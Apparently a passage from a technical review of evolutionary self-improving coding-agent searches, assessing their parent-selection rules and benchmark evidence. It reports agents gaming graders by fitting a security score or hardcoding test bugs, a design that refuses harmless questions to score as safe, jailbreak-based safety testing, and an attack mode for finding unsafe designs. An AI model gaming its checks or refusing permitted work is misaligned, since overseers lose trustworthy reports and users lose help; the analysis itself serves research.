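An agent's own score is clearly a weak guide to how well its descendants will do. The evidence for the pooled estimate is good, but less decisive than it seems if you look at only the best figures. On SWE-bench, its lead almost disappears without the weighting. Each row also comes from a different search with different agents, so the three measures weren't compared on the same agents. The pooled estimate also uses descendants that didn't exist when the search first had to decide whether to modify the agent.

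Wang and colleagues didn't test the Darwin Gödel Machine's actual rule, because they left out the novelty bonus and used the score alone. Their result supports the view that weak agents should get a chance to be parents, but it doesn't show whether counting children is a good way to give them that chance.

The three systems then ran from the same starting agent, with up to 800 single-task tests each. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks, while two Qwen models did the same jobs on Polyglot.

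| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot | Processor hours, SWE-bench | Processor hours, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | did not finish | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517 | 347 |

The new system came first on both benchmarks, but it beat the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench by only two tasks out of 60, and Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs. The reduction in computing time is much larger, and it probably comes more from running tests in parallel and dropping weak agents early than from the choice of parents. Since the systems differ in all these respects, the comparison doesn't show how much the pooled estimate contributed.

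The table also bears on the older question of whether to modify any agent or only the best. Zhang and colleagues had found a gap of 8 points on Polyglot. Here the Darwin Gödel Machine beat SICA by 1.7 points, which is about one task. On SWE-bench it led by 3.3 points, even though SICA broke down after 45% of its budget. SICA isn't identical to the reduced version in the earlier ablation, so this is not a strict replication, but it suggests that the advantage of a wider choice of parents may be much smaller than the original figures imply. (Group-Evolving Agents, another later system, also uses a rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine as its baseline.)

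A larger run gives better evidence that the search finds real improvements. With 8,000 tests on all of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score of a GPT-5 mini agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the best agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set, after removing the tasks that appear in both. It solved 40.1% of the unseen tasks, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, using the same model.

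The paper also proves that a search that knew every agent's true worth could act as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would. The proof assumes that finding proofs takes no resources, that every modification takes the same amount, and that only the final agent matters. The result explains why a search should judge agents by their descendants under those conditions, but it guarantees nothing for a search that has to estimate the descendants' quality from a few dozen test results.

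### Learning from another lineage

Both machines use the archive mainly to choose a parent. They then modify that parent starting from a single failed task, without using other agents' attempts at it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as using the archive only as a leaderboard. Their method keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents and adds two kinds of modification. One shows the agent its own attempts at two different tasks so that it can look for a recurring weakness. The other shows it how an agent from a different lineage handled the same task.

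In the second case, variety in the archive has a new use, because when one agent fails a task that a distant relative solves, the difference between their attempts is a clue to what the first agent lacks. The weaker agent then adapts the idea to its own code instead of copying the other agent's files. To make such comparisons possible, the program tests agents preferentially on tasks that another agent has already failed.

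The search raised the Polyglot score of a small open Qwen model from 50.8% to 93.3%, and the same design reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These results reflect ordinary modifications as well as the new kinds. Liu and colleagues also present a mathematical model in which comparisons speed up progress, but they assume that a comparison correctly narrows down the faulty part of the code. It is less clear whether a language model can do that reliably.

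### Letting the search improve its own method

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can rewrite their tools and workflow but not the instructions o1 follows to diagnose a failure. Those instructions are specific to coding. *Hyperagents* puts the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes modifications into one program, and the agent can edit all of it. An agent can then change how it looks for improvements as well as how it solves tasks.

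The rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stay fixed in the main experiments, so agents can change which new designs the search produces but not how it evaluates and selects them. The paper also includes preliminary work on changing the rule for choosing parents.

On Polyglot, this freedom brought no visible benefit. The new system reached 26.7% on the full benchmark and the original reached 30.7%, although the new system started from a lower score. The other two tasks are more informative because the original system's coding instructions were useless for them. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the other was to write reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers ran each version five times and report medians with 95% confidence intervals.

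| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

This experiment is better evidence for the archive than the original ablations, since it includes repeat runs and the full system beat the latest-only version at p < 0.05 on both tasks. (With five pairs of runs, the exact form of the test can reach that level only if it is one-sided and the full system wins all five pairs.) But keeping only the latest agent is the weakest alternative. The experiment doesn't include a version that always modifies the best agent, which came much closer to the full system in the earlier work.

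In the paper-review column, the starting agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, regardless of how it judged the papers. A search that never fixed the format stayed at zero, so part of the gap reflects whether a run fixed it.

For the robot, the test was to design a reward that made it raise its body as high as possible. Jumping works better than standing tall, the more obvious solution. The full system almost always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often got stuck on standing. Both keep an archive of possible parents, so the archive alone doesn't explain why the full system found jumping more often. The overall difference between the two systems was not statistically significant on either task.

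The scoring penalized specialists. The agents trained on both tasks in the same run, and an agent that failed the first few tests on either task got zero for all remaining tests on both. An agent that wrote excellent reward functions for robots but couldn't format a paper review would stay in the archive with a very low score and rarely become a parent.

Some agents developed their own ways of using past results, adding code to track scores over time and a memory for lessons learned. In one saved note, an agent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine them. Here the search uses two earlier designs together for their different strengths, which the parent formula can't do.

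These habits were useful on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad math problems. The researchers took agents from the earlier runs, froze their improvement procedures, and gave them 50 iterations. The best resulting graders reached a median score of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the original procedure. Transferring only the improvement procedure worked almost as well (0.620), so the gain didn't come from the old task-solving code. As before, though, the starting score of zero was partly due to a formatting failure. The transferred experience gave the search a faster start, but when the researchers let the whole system keep improving for 200 iterations, agents with that experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance.

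## Group-Evolving Agents: measuring novelty by the tasks an agent solves

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's novelty by comparing the tasks it solves with those other agents solve. The Darwin Gödel Machine's bonus instead rewards an agent for having few children, even if it behaves just like the rest of the archive. The search in *Group-Evolving Agents* also picks two parents at a time and lets each learn from the other's history. The resulting coding agents scored well above a Darwin Gödel Machine baseline, but the experiments don't show whether the novelty score contributed to the gain.

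### How the search picks parents

The behavior descriptor is a list with one entry per test task, a one if the agent solved it and a zero if it didn't. The program compares two agents by the cosine similarity of their lists, which for ones and zeros comes to

similarity = tasks both solve / √(tasks the first solves × tasks the second solves)

The distance between them is one minus the similarity. It is 0 if they solve exactly the same tasks and 1 if they have no solved task in common. An agent's novelty is its mean distance to its four nearest neighbors in the archive, as in novelty search. The program then ranks all archived agents by

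score = performance × √novelty

where performance is the share of tasks solved, and the top two become the parents.

This score gives little credit to a near-copy, unlike a bonus for having few children, because a near-copy should solve the same tasks as its parent, which lowers the novelty score of both. But selection is also deterministic, so an agent outside the top two cannot become a parent until the ranking changes, whereas almost any agent can in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

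The square root is meant to keep novelty from dominating. Weng and colleagues call it a mild bias and describe performance as the main criterion. An agent that performs half as well as another needs four times the novelty to match its score. This is less demanding than it sounds, because strong agents often solve nearly the same tasks and so have very little novelty.

### When failure looks like novelty

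Suppose there are 50 tasks and five strong agents. All five solve the same 29 tasks, and each solves one more that none of the others can. The other rows of the table describe agents that might join them, one at a time.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Shared with each neighbor | Novelty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the five strong agents | 30 | 29 | 0.033 | 0.11 |
| Solves 15 of the common tasks | 15 | 15 | 0.293 | 0.16 |
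| Solves 5 common tasks and 10 new ones | 15 | 5 | 0.764 | 0.26 |
| Solves 20 common tasks and 10 new ones | 30 | 20 | 0.333 | 0.35 |
| Solves nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agents with ten new tasks score highest, as they should, and the one that solves nothing scores zero. The problem is that the agent in the second row would become a parent ahead of at least four agents that can each do something unique. It has no skill that the strong agents lack and fails at half of what they can do, but its novelty is almost nine times theirs, which more than makes up for its lower performance.

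This result holds for a range of numbers. Any agent that solves between 8 and 27 of the common tasks and no others outranks the five strong agents, and one that solves 19 scores highest.

El and colleagues noted the same bias in their own similarity measure. Counting the tasks that only one of two agents solves wouldn't help here, since the count is 15 for the weak agent and each of its neighbors but only two for any pair of strong agents. Counting only the tasks that an agent solves and its neighbors don't would help, because the weak agent would then score zero and each strong agent one.

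The rule can also err in the opposite direction, by underrating good agents. If an agent solves exactly the same tasks as its four nearest neighbors, its novelty is zero, and so is its score, however good it is. The risk is greater on Polyglot, where the search used only ten tasks. Five agents that solved all ten would rank below a weaker agent with almost any other pattern of results.

Random variation between runs can also make an agent look novel. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, ran the same model twice at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness, and 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed from pass to fail or the reverse. At that rate, about six of 50 tasks would change. If a strong agent solves 30 tasks, then loses three and gains three when tested again, its old and new results share 27 tasks out of 30, a distance of 0.1. That is three times the distance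 between the strong agents in the table.

Results on SWE-bench Verified also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested each of their agents on it ten times. They estimated that one agent, with an average score of 63.5%, would solve 49.1% of the tasks in all of five attempts and 76.2% in at least one. The outcome on more than a quarter of the tasks therefore depended partly on luck. This noise raises every agent's novelty score, but it can still change which two agents rank highest. Testing every agent several times would reduce the problem but cost several times as much.

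Weng and colleagues don't report novelty scores or which parents their search picked, so it is unclear how often a failing agent or a lucky copy became a parent.

### Sharing between branches

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent inherits only from its own line of ancestors. If an agent in one branch invents a good debugging tool and an agent in another invents a better way to test fixes, no agent has both unless one of the branches reinvents the other's idea. Weng and colleagues argue that this wastes much of the archive's diversity, because a useful discovery is no longer passed on once the search stops extending its branch. Unlike animals, agents can acquire skills from distant relatives, because they can read one another's code and logs.

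For each parent, the program therefore collects:

- the changes made to its code so far
- its attempt at a randomly chosen task that it failed
- the log of that attempt, including every tool call
- the test result

Both parents receive both sets of records. Then o1 proposes changes and each parent edits its own code, much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. This produces two children.

The shared records don't fit the novelty score well. The search may pick a parent because it solves unusual tasks, but the records include only a task that parent failed, so the other parent can learn about the unusual skill only from the code changes. By contrast, the Mendel Gödel Machine of Liu and colleagues can show an agent how a distant relative handled the same task.

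The program also scores the parents separately, so the pair may not complement each other. In the invented table of five coding agents at the start, C and B would score 0.36 and 0.29 and become the parents, although C can solve everything that B can. D, which writes its own tests and solves two tasks that no other agent can, would score 0.25 and not be chosen. *The View from Nowhere* raises a related objection, that the evidence for a change still comes only from the chosen parents rather than from a comparison across the whole population.

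### The results

Weng and colleagues ran their baseline for twice as many iterations, so that both systems produced 60 agents for SWE-bench and 40 for Polyglot. Each system cost about $13,000 per run on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. The agents in both systems used Claude Haiku 4.5 at first and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 later.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 38.2% |
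| Darwin Gödel Machine baseline | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| Group-Evolving Agents | 71.0% | 88.3% |
| Leading human-designed agent | 71.8% | 52.0% |

The lead over the baseline is large on both benchmarks. The other comparisons are harder to interpret. The change of model probably accounts for part of the improvement over the starting agent. The human-designed agents ran on GPT-5, so that comparison is between models as well as designs.

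The two SWE-bench results also seem to come from different test sets. Agents first attempted 10 tasks and then 50 more, and only the top two were supposed to go on to all 500. A score of 71.0% is 355 out of 500 and can't occur on 60 tasks, while 56.7% is 34 out of 60 and can't occur on 500. If the baseline's best agent took only the 60 tasks used in the search, its score could easily be off by six points by chance. It is also more likely to be too high, because the search picked the highest of many noisy scores, so the true gap could well be larger than the reported one.

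On Polyglot, both results fit 60 tasks (53 and 41 solved), although the paper describes only 50 of those as unseen.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated tests of the same agent on all of SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst run, much less than the gaps here. But those differences reflect only the noise in testing a finished agent. Results also vary between searches, and Weng and colleagues report no repeat searches.

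### Eight tools and 17 ancestors

To test whether isolated branches lose discoveries, Weng and colleagues identified nine tools or similar functions that had driven improvements on SWE-bench. Their best agent had eight of them and the baseline's best agent had five. The baseline had discovered the other four too, but in branches that didn't lead to its best agent. This is good evidence for their argument, though it would be stronger if they had picked the nine before seeing the results.

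The ancestor counts are less persuasive. The best agent from the group search drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 for the baseline. With one parent per agent, nine ancestors form a line nine generations long. A line of about that length can include nearly twice as many ancestors if every child has two parents, whether or not the second parent contributed anything useful.

The three best agents also seem to have had much in common. All three share a debugging addition, a revision of the agent's core logic and new logic for running tests, which Weng and colleagues credit with gains of 10, 10 and 22 percentage points. These figures can only be approximate, because the gains listed for the best agent add up to 60 points, while its total improvement was 51. Still, most of the improvement seems to come from a few changes that the leading agents share, with smaller gains from the tools added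 later.

Another experiment tested sharing more directly. The researchers inserted a bug into an agent's code and paired the agent with a healthy one from its original parent group. Over five trials, the pair repaired the bug in an average of 1.4 iterations, while a broken agent working alone needed 5. This is close to the easiest possible case for sharing, because the healthy agent came from the same group and didn't have the bug.

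### Novelty or sharing?

No experiment in the paper separates the effect of the novelty score from the effect of sharing experience. The new system differs from the baseline in how it scores parents, how many it picks and what they can read. The full system beat the baseline in one search per benchmark, but this doesn't show that novelty helped. A search that shared experience between the two highest-scoring agents might have done just as well.

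Separating the effects of the novelty score and sharing would require an experiment with four versions, one for each combination of having or lacking the two. Until someone runs it, the evidence from the nine tools and the bug repairs makes sharing the more likely cause. The bug experiment did not use the novelty score, because the researchers chose the pairs themselves.

Sharing doesn't always help either. *SAGE* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could read one another's histories with agents that saw only their own, giving both the same number of attempts. In a trading game, shared histories helped DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 but hurt Kimi-K2.5. In machine-learning research, they made no clear difference to any of the five models. These results may not carry over to agents that rewrite their own code, because the agents in *SAGE* learned strategies instead.

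Pan and colleagues also varied what the agents in the trading game could see. The average score across the five models was 55.4 when agents saw only the previous winner's record, 38.6 when they saw everything and 28.2 when they saw nothing. Picking whose experience to share may therefore matter more than sharing a lot of it. This supports choosing parents carefully, but not necessarily choosing novel ones. Zhaotian Weng and Xin Eric Wang, two of the researchers behind Group-Evolving Agents, told VentureBeat that indiscriminate sharing could add noise in areas such as creative writing, where success is harder to measure than in coding.

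### Letting the meta agent read everything

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) avoids isolated branches without a novelty score or a rule for choosing parents. Its meta agent, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, can read the code, scores and full logs of every earlier design, and decides what to read and build on. A typical run tests about 60 designs over 20 iterations. In the most demanding setting, the meta agent opened a median of 82 files per iteration and consulted more than 20 earlier designs.

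On three text-classification datasets, the best design found this way averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-made one. An ablation suggests that the logs mattered most. The median design scored 50.0% when the meta agent could read the logs, 34.6% when it had only code and scores, and 34.9% when it had summaries instead of the logs.

This seems to contradict El and colleagues' finding that showing a meta agent every earlier design doesn't help. But their meta agent was GPT-4o, a much older model, and it got the whole archive in one prompt, while Lee and colleagues' meta agent could search for the files it needed.

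### Different tests for different branches

Full access to the past doesn't stop a search from putting all its effort into one approach. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches for Agent Harness Optimization*, address this by splitting Meta-Harness into two branches and gradually giving them different test tasks. Both branches start with the same designs and tasks. Once each has at least five designs, the program takes the five best from each branch after every iteration and counts how many solve each task:

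- If all ten solve it, both branches drop the task.
- If one branch has at least two more successes than the other, it keeps the task and the other branch drops it.
- Otherwise, the task stays where it is.

Each branch ranks its designs only on the tasks it still has. A design that is good at unusual tasks can therefore rise to the top of its branch as the tasks that favored other designs are removed. In one run on olympiad math, a branch went from 44 tasks to 40, and a design that worked out solutions freely replaced one specialized in geometry as the leader. Later designs in that branch built on the new leader.

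The other branch led to designs that check answers against concrete examples. In one problem, an agent had to find all polynomials that turn numbers made up only of ones, such as 11 and 111, into other such numbers. Two candidate answers differed on whether a parameter could be negative. The agent tested a polynomial that the narrower answer excluded, found that it worked, and kept the broader answer.

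Here a branch gains nothing by failing tasks. The weak agent in the earlier table would win no tasks for its branch, because the strong agents solve every task it solves. Because of the margin of two, a single lucky result is also usually not enough to move a task.

Every five iterations, the meta agent also rewrites each branch's instructions based on what has worked in that branch. At the end, a language model routes each new problem to the best design from one of the two branches. Dong and colleagues tested the result on tasks the search had not used. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of long command-line tasks.

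| System | Math, Gemini 3 Flash | Math, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed design | 46.5% | 27.0% | 43.1% | 62.8% |
| Meta-Harness | 46.0% | 29.0% | 44.8% | 63.6% |
| Two branches and a router | 62.0% | 30.5% | 50.0% | 66.0% |

Only the improvement in the first column is clearly larger than chance. In the other three columns, the two-branch system solved three more problems out of 200, three more out of 58 and six more out of 250. In the three settings with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where Dong and colleagues counted tokens, it used 1.5 to 2.2 times as many as Meta-Harness.

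Unlike Weng and colleagues, Dong and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, on the math problems with Gemini. Two independent branches with a router scored 51.0%, five points more than a single Meta-Harness search. Rewriting only the instructions gave 50.0%, dividing only the tasks gave 54.0%, and doing both gave 62.0%. Dividing the tasks alone therefore added only three points, and most of the gain appeared when each branch could also adapt its instructions to its tasks. Dong and colleagues caution that they repeated few of their evaluations.

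The router is useful because the two winning designs solve different problems. In each setting, the two together solved 4 to 9 percentage points more of the test problems than the better design alone. On math with Gemini, 40 problems were solvable by only one of the two designs, and the router picked the right one for 30 of them. But in two of the four settings, the router did slightly worse than using the better design every time.

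### Searching and testing on the same tasks

Dong and colleagues warn that many recent studies search and test on overlapping tasks, which can exaggerate how much the designs have improved, so they kept their own test tasks separate. They cite *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which divided the 89 tasks of a newer version of Terminal-Bench into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing a winner and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the starting design and the evolved designs each solved 63.2% of the final tasks.

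A separate experiment used the same 89 tasks for search and testing. The evolved designs averaged 69.7%, compared with 67.6% for the starting design. Running the starting design five times on each task and using the tests to pick a successful attempt reached 82.0% on a similar budget. Much of the apparent benefit of searching over designs can therefore come from having several tries.

Wang and colleagues tested only one search method, with a budget of five rounds, so their result doesn't show that evolved designs never generalize. In *HarnessBank* (2026), six evolved designs gained 65% to 148% as much on tasks the search had not used as on the tasks it had used.

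For Group-Evolving Agents, the overlap between search and test tasks on SWE-bench is small if the winner's 71.0% comes from all 500 tasks, since at most 60 of those were used in the search. A 20-point gain on those 60 tasks alone would have raised the total by only 2.4 points, far less than the winner's 14-point lead over the baseline.

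## AgentBreeder: the best agents of each cluster, scored for safety

A new agent design may solve more tasks than its parent and also be easier to trick into giving harmful answers. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Group-Evolving Agents don't account for this when they choose parents, because they score agents only on coding tasks. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) scores each design for safety as well as capability. It groups designs with similar code and breeds from those with the best trade-offs between the two in each group.

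The designs are multi-agent systems, in which copies of one language model play different roles and exchange messages before answering. These agents used GPT-4o mini, and the meta agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search started from the seven hand-made designs that Hu and colleagues used in Meta Agent Search and reused much of their prompt, including the request for "interestingly new" systems.

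### From text to parents

Each generation has five steps:

1. The program scores the new designs on one capability benchmark and one safety benchmark.
2. An OpenAI model turns each design's name and code into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Here the list has 12 numbers.
3. The program regroups the whole archive. It starts with every design in a cluster of its own and merges the closest clusters until those left are more than 0.7 apart.
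4. Within each cluster, it looks for designs that no other beats. A design drops out only if another in its cluster is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The remaining designs form the cluster's Pareto front, or trade-off front, and are its elites.
5. The program picks elites at random from all the clusters, and the meta agent alters one or combines two. It does this until there are ten new designs.

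The program never deletes a design, so one that loses its elite status can regain it if a later regrouping separates it from the design that beat it.

The safety benchmark, SaladData, consists of harmful questions disguised with various jailbreaking methods. During the search, each design answered 100 of them, and a language model judged the answers using yes-or-no questions based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

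### What the 12 numbers measure

An embedding doesn't require features chosen by hand, as MAP-Elites does, and Rosser and Foerster hoped it would capture a design's structure and some of its logic as well as its name. But it is computed from text alone, before the agent has answered anything. A copy with a new name and reworded prompts may therefore avoid competing with the original, much like a program with renamed variables in *RankEvolve*.

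In one of the published designs, the Optimized-Hierarchical-Expert-Panel, experts in physics, biology and chemistry each analyze the question, a devil's advocate challenges them, and they give revised answers. A synthesis expert then combines the results, and a validator produces the final answer. But the code puts the revised answers in a list that no later step reads, and it never passes the synthesis to the validator, so four of the eleven model calls can't affect the result. Deleting them would change the design's text, and so its embedding, but not the agent's behavior.

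*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tested how well differences in code predict differences in results. It measured how much 137 designs from its own searches for secure coding agents overlapped in words, lines and program structure. Among the 31 designs with scores, distance in code had almost no correlation with distance in scores (0.03). Designs differed about 2.6 times as much in words and lines as in structure, which suggests that much of the apparent variety was rewording.

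The number of distinct kinds also depended on the cutoff. Yu and colleagues counted 112 kinds when designs had to be within 0.001 of each other to be treated as the same kind, and nine when the cutoff was 0.05.

This is indirect evidence about AgentBreeder. Yu and colleagues didn't test embeddings, which should handle rewording better than a count of shared words. They also compared total scores, and two agents with the same total may solve different tasks. But AgentBreeder also depends on a cutoff, and Rosser and Foerster report results only for 0.7.

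### More clusters, less selection

The cutoff determines how strongly the program selects. In this invented archive, the first three designs have similar text, and so do the last three.

| Design | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 70 | 40 |
| Vote | 66 | 35 |
| Checker | 60 | 60 |
| Solo | 55 | 30 |
| Critic | 50 | 50 |
| Refuser | 30 | 95 |

With a high cutoff, all six designs are in one cluster. Panel beats Vote and Solo on both scores, and Checker beats Critic, so the three elites are Panel, Checker and Refuser.

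With a lower cutoff, the archive splits into two clusters of three. Solo and Critic also become elites because the designs that beat them are in the other cluster, so Vote is the only design that isn't an elite.

With a very low cutoff, every design is alone in its cluster, so all six are elites, even Vote, which is worse than Panel in both respects. Picking a random elite is then the same as picking a random design from the archive, so the scores no longer influence the search.

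Rosser and Foerster note this effect and describe 0.7 as a balance between performance and diversity. They don't report how many clusters their runs produced, so it is unclear how strong the selection was. The archive held 207 designs by the end of a run. If these formed ten clusters, most designs would have had many rivals in their cluster, but with 150, many would have had none.

### The defensive runs

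In the main experiment, the search optimized for both scores. It ran for 20 generations on each of three capability benchmarks and cost about $600 in total. For each benchmark, Rosser and Foerster then picked one design that did well overall and tested it on 250 new questions per benchmark. They measured helpfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly.

| Benchmark | Capability, best hand-made design | Capability, chosen design | Safety | Helpfulness |
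|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The safest hand-made design scored 40.8% on safety. The three chosen designs scored 111%, 107% and 21% higher than that, and the paper's headline figure of a 79.4% gain is the average of the three.

The chosen DROP design was much safer but scored lower on DROP than six of the seven hand-made ones, although Rosser and Foerster say that capability stayed the same or improved. Another design from that run scored 79.0% on DROP, about the same as the best hand-made one, but only 46.4% on safety. It isn't clear that any design from the run was both much safer and as capable as the best hand-made one.

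The baseline is also uncertain. One of the hand-made designs scored 55.6% on safety in a separate 500-question evaluation in the same paper. With that score as the baseline, the average gain would be about 32%, and the chosen GPQA design would be less safe than the baseline.

Scoring for safety probably helped. When Rosser and Foerster ran the search for capability alone, the best designs scored 39.4%, 58.0% and 43.8% on safety, all lower than the chosen designs in the table. But they also retested three designs from the original Meta Agent Search, which had no safety objective, and these scored 57.0%, 76.4% and 61.0%. The last, from GPQA, is well above the 49.2% of AgentBreeder's chosen design. The Meta Agent Search designs may have scored well by refusing more often, which can't be ruled out because the paper doesn't report their helpfulness.

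No experiment tests the clusters. That would take a run with the whole archive in a single cluster, or with parents drawn at random.

The system also has an attack mode, which looks for capable but unsafe designs so that developers can find such weaknesses before release.

### The design that declined to answer

The safest design came from the GPQA run and scored 95.2% on safety, largely by declining to answer. Rosser and Foerster found that some designs gave a stock apology to any question outside their domain, which counts as a safe response to a harmful request. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are harmless, this design scored 49.6%, while the hand-made designs all scored at least 85%.

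The problem was hard to see from its capability score of 31.2% on GPQA, which was about as good as the hand-made designs' scores. A design can answer GPQA's multiple-choice questions and decline everything else without losing points on either objective. The search may have encouraged this, because one of the instructions for altering designs was to add a fail-safe that returns a default output when it detects harmful patterns. If the fail-safe triggers too easily, the design will refuse harmless requests too.

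A trade-off front will keep such designs, because only a design at least as safe could remove the safest one in a cluster, and there is none unless two designs tie. In the invented archive, Refuser is an elite at every cutoff, and it would still be one if its capability fell to zero. Unlike a cell in MAP-Elites, a trade-off front can keep a poor design even when it has many rivals. That design is also as likely as any other elite to become a parent.

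Rosser and Foerster detected the problem by measuring helpfulness, and they excluded such designs when they picked the best ones. But the search did not use helpfulness, so it could still produce new designs from the excluded ones. If they had counted the refusing design as the best of the GPQA run, the average safety gain would have been 117% instead of 79.4%.

Adding helpfulness as a third objective wouldn't have removed the design, because it would still have been the safest. Nor would picking the highest total have been enough:

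| Design from the GPQA run | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 | 176.0 |
| Chosen | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 | 172.8 |
| Most capable | 39.2 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 148.8 |

The refusing design's safety score makes up for its refusals, so it has the highest total even with helpfulness included, and someone had to decide not to count it.

A simpler remedy is to require a minimum level of usefulness before comparing trade-offs, much like the minimal criteria in novelty search. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which evolves agents to withstand malicious instructions, lets a design compete to become a parent only if it remains useful on ordinary tasks. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) also considers usefulness, but at the end of the search, when it picks a winner by attack success rate and performance on harmless tasks.

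### Searching for working and secure code

Yu and colleagues avoid text descriptors altogether. Their agents write code, which has to pass its tests and withstand a known exploit. Harmony Harness keeps a handful of designs, each the best so far for a different weighting of functionality and security. For weights w₁ and w₂, a design's shortfall is

shortfall = the larger of w₁ × (F − f) and w₂ × (S − s)

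where f and s are its functionality and security, and F and S are the best values of each that the search has seen. The design with the smallest shortfall holds the place for that weighting.

With capability and safety as the two objectives, the best values in the invented archive are 70 and 95. With equal weights of 0.5, Checker wins with a shortfall of 17.5, against 20 for Refuser and 27.5 for Panel. With weights of 0.2 on capability and 0.8 on safety, Refuser wins with a shortfall of 8, against 28 for Checker. Extreme designs can therefore survive here too, but only in places whose weights strongly favour one objective.

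To choose a design for actual use, Yu and colleagues take the lower of each design's two scores and pick the design with the highest result. This rule would pick Checker, whose lower score is 60, while adding the two scores would favor Refuser by 125 to 120. In AgentBreeder's GPQA run, the rule would have rejected the refusing design but picked the most capable one, whose helpfulness was only 57.6%, so a separate check for refusals is still needed.

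The final measure is stricter because an agent gets credit for a task only if its code is both functional and secure. When Yu and colleagues selected for security alone, the security score rose from 56.7% to 66.7%, but the share of tasks that met both conditions stayed at 46.7%. The gain came from tasks that the agent failed to solve, which is equivalent to refusing to answer.

The table shows this joint score on SecRepoBench, where agents fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Each column covers 30 tasks, and every system used Gemini 3.6 Flash.

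| System | Tasks used in the search | New tasks, familiar crash types | New tasks, new crash types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 46.7% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Meta-Harness, both objectives | 53.3% | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, combined score | 60.0% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% |

The gains on new tasks are large, but the different weightings probably explain little of them. Harmony Harness also separates general tools from those specific to one benchmark and plans a new workflow for each task. With those features kept, replacing the weightings with a simple weighted sum lowered the score on the search tasks from 76.7% to 70.0%, a difference of two tasks. There were also few trade-offs to preserve. In one run on SecRepoBench, the front never held more than two designs, and by the third generation one design was best on both objectives.

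Yu and colleagues also show that a search can overfit a security score as badly as any other score. One variant let the meta agent read the grader's raw error messages and accepted every child that didn't lose functionality. It reached 100% on both objectives by fitting the measurement on those 30 tasks, but the code its agents wrote was not secure. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs also produced agents with details of the search tasks' bugs written into them, such as one that assumed every fault was an out-of-bounds write. This probably explains why the Darwin Gödel Machine's lead over the starting design disappeared on new crash types.

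### Control and creativity

These failures bear on a wider dispute about whether searches that reward diversity help or harm safety. Some of the early concern came from within the field. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that there is a basic tension between creativity and control. Clune had helped invent MAP-Elites, and Lehman had helped invent novelty search.

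Ecoffet and colleagues mainly argue that the designer of an open-ended search has only indirect influence. In an ordinary search, the designer specifies what a good product is, whereas in an open-ended one the designer sets up incentives and hopes for good results, much as a regulator does with an economy. Tighter control should make the results safer, but it also removes the freedom that made the search worth running. They compare a society with free research and open publication to one where a central agency decides what scientists may study. The free society discovers more, but its discoveries may include new weapons.

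Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know how bad the problem is. People bred docile dogs from wolves, which suggests that an open-ended process can be steered, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and caused great damage. They propose a test based on MAP-Elites, in which a search must find good designs for some niches without ever discovering high-scoring ones for forbidden niches. AgentBreeder is poorly suited to this test because it has to run a design to learn that it is unsafe. Running an unsafe design does no harm when it only answers benchmark questions, but it could when the agent has access to real accounts.

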